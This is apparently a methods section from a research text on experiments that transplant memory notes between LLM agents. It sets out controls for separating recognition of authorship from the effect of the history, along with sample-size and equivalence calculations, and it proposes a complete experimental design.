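Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, ran the most careful of these tests. They measured how much a memory $m$ improves the result on a task $t$ by running the reader twice, with the same unrelated text around it:

$$\Delta U(m,t)=R(t\mid\text{with } m)-R(t\mid\text{without } m)$$

In the main runs, the reward $R$ was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the result without the memory removes much of the difference in skill between readers, as an empty-store baseline does in a transplant. The model that wrote a memory never saw the later question, so it couldn't put the answer in the memory on purpose.

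In a preregistered part of their study, Yang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B each write memories of visits to web pages, then had each model read both sets. They tested free-form summaries and structured records. They found no reliable advantage for a model's own memories, and their margins of error rule out an advantage larger than 3.8 percentage points. The set-up could detect differences of a useful size, since it had shown a 9.8-point difference between the two readers.

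But the memories in this test barely improved any reader's accuracy. On questions that the full page text could answer, the full text raised accuracy by 34 points, while gpt-oss-120b's summaries raised it by only 3. Most of the summaries left out the answer. A reader that ignored every summary by the other model would therefore have lost about 3 points, and the test could rule out only losses of 3.8 points or more.

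The full text was useful, but no model wrote it, so it could not be part of the comparison. In the 18% of cases where a summary kept the answer, it raised accuracy by 25 points. A large enough test restricted to such summaries could detect even a moderate discount.

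## Controls that separate recognition from the effect of the history

A plain transplant changes which agent reads the notes, how familiar their wording is, and often where they appear in the context. Controls change these factors one at a time. Most of the controls have a precedent in published work on agent memory, though of these controls Alisch and colleagues used only the re-import in their transplants.

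### Giving an agent its own memory back

In a re-import control, the researcher exports an agent's own memory file, closes the session and loads the file into a new session, following the same steps as in a transplant. Comparing this agent with an undisturbed one shows the effects of the procedure itself, such as the loss of the open conversation. The re-imported donor is the right comparison for the recipient because both start a new session with only a memory file.

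*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a carefully controlled memory experiment. The researchers split each run at the point where the software first replaced the agent's context and the agent had to rely on its saved files. One branch kept its memory files, another got blank ones, and a third got files of the same length from a different task. The task state, remaining budget and all other files were the same across branches. Compared with intact memory, blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and files from another task lowered it by 11.5. The branch with intact memory went through the same split, so the interruption can't explain these losses.

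The control can mislead if it runs at a different time from the transplant, because companies change the models behind their services. Tian developed a test that checks whether a reply came from a given model by comparing it with fresh samples from that model. When Tian collected the samples two to four days after the replies, the test wrongly rejected 3 of 24 genuine Claude Sonnet sessions (12.5%), against an intended rate of 5%. When the samples came from the same time as the replies, the error rate fell to about 5%. Three sessions are few, but running the re-import and the transplant side by side requires nothing extra.

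### Memory from another run of the same agent

A same-persona transplant is possible wherever someone has run an agent more than once. Alisch and colleagues ran their main world ten times from the same starting point without fixing the random seeds, so each persona has ten histories in much the same style. These histories differ a good deal. On average, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs of agents became lasting contacts in each world. Across all ten worlds, 544 different pairs became lasting contacts at least once, but only 23 did so in four or more worlds.

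An agent's memory from one world may therefore centre on someone it barely knows in another. Giving the agent that memory in the second world would show whether it seeks out its friend from the first when the writing style doesn't reveal the transplant. Alisch and colleagues have the archives to run this test but don't report doing so.

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) comes close to such a control. Its agents keep a running summary of their task, and the researchers replaced each summary with one from another task, leaving the weights and everything else unchanged. Control agents had their summaries reset at the same moment. In a task about finding a key, the recipients went to the location of the donor's key on their next attempt far more often than the controls did, and they then opened fewer doors. An agent can thus follow another history and perform worse as a result when the same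 policy wrote both summaries.

If the other run's agent reads the donor's notes in a fresh session, it has the same context as the re-imported donor. A reliable gap between the two would therefore come from something outside the notes, such as an old conversation or a follow connection.

The control can also fail if the notes contradict the recipient's surroundings. An agent whose notes describe Mary as a close friend may write to Mary, who has no record of the friendship. Testing a copy of the agent outside the running world avoids this.

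### Filler in place of a history

An empty memory store removes text as well as history, so it is a weak baseline by itself. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026), GPT-4o-mini drove a simulated car through highway merges. It avoided a collision in 51% of trials without memory, 66–67% with two kinds of retrieved memory, and 80% with irrelevant padding of matched length. If the empty store had been the only baseline, the improvement with retrieved memory would have looked like an effect of experience.

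Those memories came from one set of eight practice drives. When Jia and Li built memories from ten different sets, each kind of memory beat the empty store with only one of the ten, and the average effect was about −20 points. One donor's history is also a single sample, so a transplant experiment needs several donors.

Notes with irrelevant content don't always have this much effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's private habits, such as impatience or thrift, before unrelated professional tasks. They compared these with neutral memories of the same structure, length and level of detail. The memories of habits worsened 38–83% of the critical settings in the agents' tool calls, depending on the model, while the neutral memories worsened only 5–12%. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), however,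 research agents with notes from an unrelated series of tasks had final gains comparable to those from relevant notes, at least for Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4.

Researchers could also vary who writes the filler in a transplant, though this is untested. The donor and the recipient would each write notes of equal length about something irrelevant to the test, such as the office plants. If the donor's filler changed the recipient's choices and the recipient's own filler did not, foreign style would have an effect with no history involved. Researchers would have to check that the filler is irrelevant, since a donor preoccupied with punctuality may bring it up even in notes about plants.

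### Rewording every memory

Rewording tests the effect of style more directly. A third model, unrelated to the donor and the recipient, rewrites every note in a plain style, and both agents read the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shipping agents' questionnaire scores shift from their empty-store baselines as follows:

| Wording of the notes | Donor's shift | Recipient's shift | Gap |
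|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Neutral | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The gap falls by 0.17, so that much of it goes with the wording. Nearly all of the change is in the recipient, which gains 0.15 while the donor loses 0.02. If both agents give the neutral notes the same weight $w$, the earlier equations become

$$wh + k = 0.48 \qquad \text{and} \qquad wh = 0.45,$$

so the apparent effect of having chosen, $k$, is 0.03 instead of the 0.20 that a plain transplant suggests. With fixed weights even the 0.03 can't come from choosing, and probably reflects a difference in how the two personas respond to the same facts.

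A researcher should report all four shifts, because the gap would also fall to 0.03 if the recipient's shift stayed at 0.30 and the donor's dropped to 0.33. That would mean the donor had been giving extra weight to its own wording, and that the history alone produces a shift of about 0.30 instead of 0.45.

Rewording can also increase recognition, as Mahbub and Feng (2025) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, which tested models that judged answers to reading questions. Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. But when each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style, recognition and self-preference went up. Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges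 chose the one they agreed with.

The decisions recorded in a transplant's notes also express opinions, so they can still indicate authorship after the notes are reworded in a neutral style. For example, a thrifty agent may read that it paid for North eight times and treat this as another agent's conduct, however plain the wording. Neither the donor nor the recipient should do the rewriting, since either would tend to put the notes into its own style.

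### What rewording removes

The main objection to rewriting is that it can remove habits and details along with style. "North again, as always" could become "The order went with North", which drops the habit. The gap might then shrink because the history became weaker. Two human annotators who checked Tian's paraphrases found that 6–18% had lost important content. Rewriting a history in the recipient's or a third model's style had 20–40% smaller effects when unusually short paraphrases were excluded.

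In the worked example, lost content is an unlikely explanation because the recipient's shift rose. Lost content could still explain the rise if the rewrite dropped warnings, such as a remark that North had twice been late. To check for missing facts, experimenters can give both versions to a model with no other part in the experiment and ask it the same questions about each, such as which courier was late and who made the decision. This quiz would not detect changes in tone or emphasis.

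Mahbub and Feng measured how strongly each judge reacted to synonyms swapped into its own answers and to the same kind of change in answers by two other models. The judges reacted much more to changes in their own answers, so damage to the text can't account for most of the effect. In a transplant, an agent with a third persona could read both the original and the rewritten notes. If its shift falls from 0.40 with the original to 0.30 with the rewrite, the rewrite has probably removed about a quarter of the history's effect. If its shift rises, the original notes may have been hard to follow.

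Another control, proposed but not yet tried, is a sham rewrite, in which the third model rewrites the notes but keeps the donor's style. This is about as likely to lose content as the neutral rewrite. If the gap stays near 0.20 after the sham rewrite and closes only with neutral wording, the donor's style is responsible for the gap.

Rewriting the notes can also bring their vocabulary closer to the test's. If a rewrite turns "on time" into "punctual" and the questionnaire asks about punctuality, scores may rise for that reason alone. Dabas and colleagues gave each task memories from another task, chosen to share no terms with the request or the tool's settings. The effect kept 85% of its size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. Closer vocabulary would probably raise the donor's score as well as the recipient's, but in the worked example only the recipient's rose.

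### Crossing true authorship with stated authorship

An experiment can separate the effect of an authorship label from the effect of the text by having each agent read its own notes and another agent's notes, each once with a true label and once with a false one. Changing the label on the same notes shows the effect of stated authorship. If both writers recorded the same events, the effect of true authorship is the difference between the two sets of notes when their labels name the same author.

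An experimenter can control the history by scripting its events. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 small worlds, each with two tools of known reliability. A script recorded that an earlier agent had used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the outcome. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read one memory item and picked a tool. Each fresh session also had the full record, in which the better tool was still the better one.

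After the better tool failed by chance, readers given the lesson from that failure picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, averaged over 11 models. Readers given an irrelevant note, or a lesson written after a success, did so in 0.4%. The lesson had almost no effect when the reader's own record reported a success instead of a failure.

This arrangement also removes the bias that Church described, because a donor can't choose a history that suits its persona. However, no agent made the recorded choice, so the experiment can measure the effect of a written lesson but not the effect of choosing. Each model also read only lessons it had written itself. The experiment would become a test of authorship if the models read each other's lessons under true and false labels, but nobody seems to have run that version.

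The nearest precedent for the full crossing is Khullar and colleagues' work on how a model rates its own and others' actions. They warn that tests using text the model didn't write will often understate the bias, so a transplant study that only changed the labels on another agent's notes could miss it.

A label can also imply more than whose notes they are. "Another agent's notes" may suggest that the other agent had different customers or cheaper parcels, which would be a good reason to rely on the notes less. Both labels should therefore say that the writer had the same job and the same customers. Even then, the agent may not believe the label, so the researcher has to check who the agent thinks wrote the notes.

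### Keeping placement and format the same

Identical placement removes a difference that could be mistaken for recognition, but it doesn't measure anything and is easy to get wrong. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares the same facts under a "MEMORY" heading and as plain text before a question. The plain version also leaves out the memory system's standard instructions, so an effect could come from either change, although the paper describes the framing as the only difference.

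Comparing the two assembled contexts character by character would catch this, along with any tags that a transcript viewer hides. Neutral prose can also keep the donor's layout. Tian removed markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bullets and bold type, from inherited conversations. The markdown accounted for 63% of the shift towards the earlier model's style when a cheaper model from the same company took over, and for 23% with open-weight recipients.

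A donor's past choices often appear in its own turns, and moving them to a file to keep placement identical may remove the cue that makes the donor treat them as its own. A study of how agents persist in their habits should therefore include a donor whose conversation is still open, and report its score separately from the re-imported donor's.

### Measuring recognition on a copy

Asking an agent whether it wrote its notes can change what it does next, so researchers should ask a copy instead. Alisch and colleagues ran their personality tests on rebuilt copies, and their larger set of transplants took 15,972 sessions without affecting the running world. A researcher could save an agent after its eleventh shipping order, rebuild it and ask the copy whether it wrote the notes.

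That copy has the agent's last choice in its context and may treat it as evidence. An agent that has just picked South may disown notes that favour North because they conflict with that choice. A second copy, taken just before the choice, avoids this, and comparing the two copies' answers shows how much the choice influenced the first.

The researcher must also ask the same question of agents that hold their own memories, to count false alarms. Suppose copies of the recipient deny writing the donor's notes in 60% of trials and deny writing their own in 50%. Balanced accuracy is then (60 + 50) / 2 = 55%, barely above chance. Without the second figure, the researcher might report that the recipient detected most of the transplants.

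For models that expose their token probabilities, the researcher can also record average entropy and surprise on each memory, with the persona prompt and the rest of the context in place. The researcher likewise needs to compare these figures with those for the agent's own memory. If rewording closes the gap in choices but the notes are still less predictable to the recipient than to the donor, predictability is a poor explanation for the original gap.

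Experimenters need to record behaviour separately from detection because detection and resistance barely correlate. Useful signs include checking a note against the original invoice before acting on it, calling the writer "the previous agent", and going back to the courier the agent favours when its memory store is empty. An agent may also do these things with its own notes, so they suggest a response to foreign text only if they occur more often than in both the donor with its memory re-imported and the recipient with its own memory.

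### Keeping the runs in which the agent noticed

It is tempting to drop every run in which the recipient noticed the transplant and to analyse the rest as clean. This can create a gap where there was none. In an invented case, half of 100 histories suit the recipient's persona and half conflict with it, and noticing has no effect on the choice of courier:

| History | Runs | Picks North | Notices | Left after dropping | Of these, pick North |
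|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the recipient | 50 | 80% | 20% | 40 | 32 |
| Conflicts with the recipient | 50 | 40% | 60% | 20 | 8 |

The recipient picks North in 60% of its 100 runs. After the researcher drops the 40 runs in which it noticed, it picks North in 40 of the remaining 60, or 67%. If the donor also picks North in 60% of runs, the recipient now appears to pick North 7 points more often than the donor, although the true gap is zero. The gap appears because the dropped runs mostly had conflicting histories, which lead to fewer choices of North.

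Adjusting statistically for noticing fails for the same reason. The recipient picked North in only 20 of the 40 runs in which it noticed, so noticing seems to lower the rate by 17 points even though it had no effect on the choice. If noticing does affect the choice, adjusting for it also removes part of the effect under study. A safer design keeps every run and varies how recognisable the notes are by changing their wording and labels.

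Some selection is harmless. Ganz and colleagues compared handoffs only on tasks where the first model was still working at the switch point under all four kinds of handoff. Whether it was still working was settled before the handoffs began to differ, so the kind of handoff couldn't influence the selection. Noticing, by contrast, happens after the recipient has read the notes, so the kind of handoff can affect it.

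Refusals and unreadable answers leave no choice to analyse, so Nakayashiki recalculated each result twice, counting all the missing answers one way and then the other. The main effect stayed between 0.112 and 0.113 because few answers were missing. If many recipients refused to act on a donor's notes, the two figures would be far apart, showing that the remaining runs could settle little.

### How many pairs an experiment needs

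For a paired comparison, the number of donor–recipient pairs is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and $\delta$ the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ if it exists.

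In Alisch and colleagues' twenty pairs, the difference between the two kinds of transplant had a standard deviation of 0.067. The formula gives a detectable effect of 2.80 × 0.067 / √20 ≈ 0.042, which a small-sample correction raises to 0.044. Detecting half that effect, 0.022, takes about 75 pairs, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Detecting the leftover gap of 0.03 in the rewording example would take about 41 pairs.

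The 0.17 associated with the wording is a difference between two gaps, so it includes the noise in both. If each gap has a standard deviation of 0.067 and they vary independently, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.095, and twenty pairs are enough to detect a difference of about 0.062. These figures only illustrate the method, since a donor–recipient gap may vary more or less than the comparison from which the 0.067 was taken.

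Repeated tests of one pair don't count as tests of new pairs, because successive checkpoints resemble each other. For their first pair, Alisch and colleagues estimated that ten checkpoints gave about as much information as 6.7 independent ones. Adding recipients doesn't make up for having only one donor. If the true gap varies between donors with a standard deviation of 0.05, a study with one donor keeps that uncertainty however many recipients it has. Ten donors reduce it to about 0.016.

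A pilot can reveal flaws in the method that make a study seem to need more data. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray planned their sample using 12 separate histories and first calculated that they needed 248. The notes had kept as little as 46% of the necessary evidence, which made the scores unstable. After they improved the note-taking, the number needed fell to 48.

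### Supporting a claim of no effect

A small experiment may miss a large gap, so failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. An equivalence test requires evidence that any gap is small. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as ±0.05, and tests whether the data rule out a gap beyond it in either direction. This means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

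Alisch and colleagues found a 0.037 advantage of memory over persona transplants, with a 90% interval from 0.011 to 0.063. The interval excludes zero and lies within ±0.075 but not within ±0.05, so the difference is probably real and smaller than 0.075. Nakayashiki handled this kind of result well by fixing the phrase "bounded below 0.10" before collecting data. The phrase clearly doesn't mean "no effect", because it described the result for Claude Haiku 5.5, an estimate of 0.047 with a 95% interval entirely above zero.

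The leftover gap of 0.03 is an example of an inconclusive result. With twenty pairs and a standard deviation of 0.067, its 95% interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.061, so the gap is not significant. Its 90% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.056, so the data don't establish that it is equivalent to zero within ±0.05 either. If the true gap were zero, about 17 pairs would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within ±0.05, but a margin of ±0.02 would require about 98.

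The equivalence margin should depend on the gap the study aims to explain. If the original gap was 0.06, ruling out effects above 0.05 still leaves room for an effect that accounts for most of it. Equivalence also means little unless the memories change behaviour.

### A complete design

The following proposed design combines these controls. Nobody appears to have run all of it. All agents share one fixed-weight model and differ in their persona prompts. Twelve donors each handle ten shipping orders, in several separate runs, with the late parcels chosen at random. Seven recipients per donor give 84 pairs, and the analysis accounts for variation between donors. Except where the table shows otherwise, the notes keep their original wording and appear in a new session under the same heading, which presents them as the reader's own.

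| Arm | Agent that reads | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed donor | Donor | Its own notes, with its old conversation still open |
| Re-imported donor | Donor | Its own notes |
| Same-persona transplant | The donor's agent from another run | The donor's notes |
| Plain transplant | Recipient | The donor's notes |
| Changed label | Donor and recipient | The donor's notes, labelled as another agent's |
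| Neutral wording | Donor and recipient | The donor's notes, reworded by a third model |
| Sham rewrite | Donor and recipient | The donor's notes, rewritten in the donor's style |
| Recipient's own memory | Recipient | Notes it wrote about the same orders |
| Baselines | Donor and recipient | Filler of matched length, or an empty store |

To create its own memory, the recipient reads a bare log of the donor's orders and writes notes from it. Copies of the agents in every arm with notes answer the questions about authorship. Agents with a third persona read all three versions of the donor's notes to check whether any content was lost.

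| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed donor and re-imported donor | The open conversation and the copying procedure |
| Re-imported donor and same-persona transplant | Anything outside the notes that still affects the agent |
| Re-imported donor and plain transplant | The gap that needs explaining |
| That gap under sham and under neutral wording | The part that goes with the donor's style |
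| The same notes under the two labels | The effect of stated authorship |
| Recipient with the donor's notes and with its own | The effect of who wrote up the same orders, including what each writer chose to record |
| Any arm with a history and the filler | The effect of the history beyond that of extra text |

Suppose the gap is 0.20 in the plain transplant and stays there after the sham rewrite, but neutral wording raises the recipient's shift enough to bring the gap within the chosen margin. If the third-persona readers respond equally to all versions, the recipient was discounting the donor's style. This conclusion would be stronger if the recipient also gave full weight to its own notes about the same orders.

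If the gap remains with neutral wording and changed labels, the personas probably respond differently to the same facts. The gap would then be about the same size with the recipient's own notes as with the donor's. If the recipient's own notes close the gap, the two writers may have recorded different details, and the quiz on the contents would show which details differed.

If a donor stands out only while its conversation is open, its persistence comes from the contents of that conversation or from seeing its choices in its own turns. A gap between the re-imported donor and the same-persona transplant would point to a fault in the set-up, unless the donor had trained on its own sessions. In that case, the gap would be evidence that some effect of its history was stored in its weights.

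The recipient's copies might deny writing the donor's notes far more often than they deny writing their own, while the gap in choices stays within the margin. Recognition would then be present but harmless for this test. If there is no gap in any arm and the notes clearly outperform the filler, a plain transplant between these agents would have given the right answer without the extra arms.
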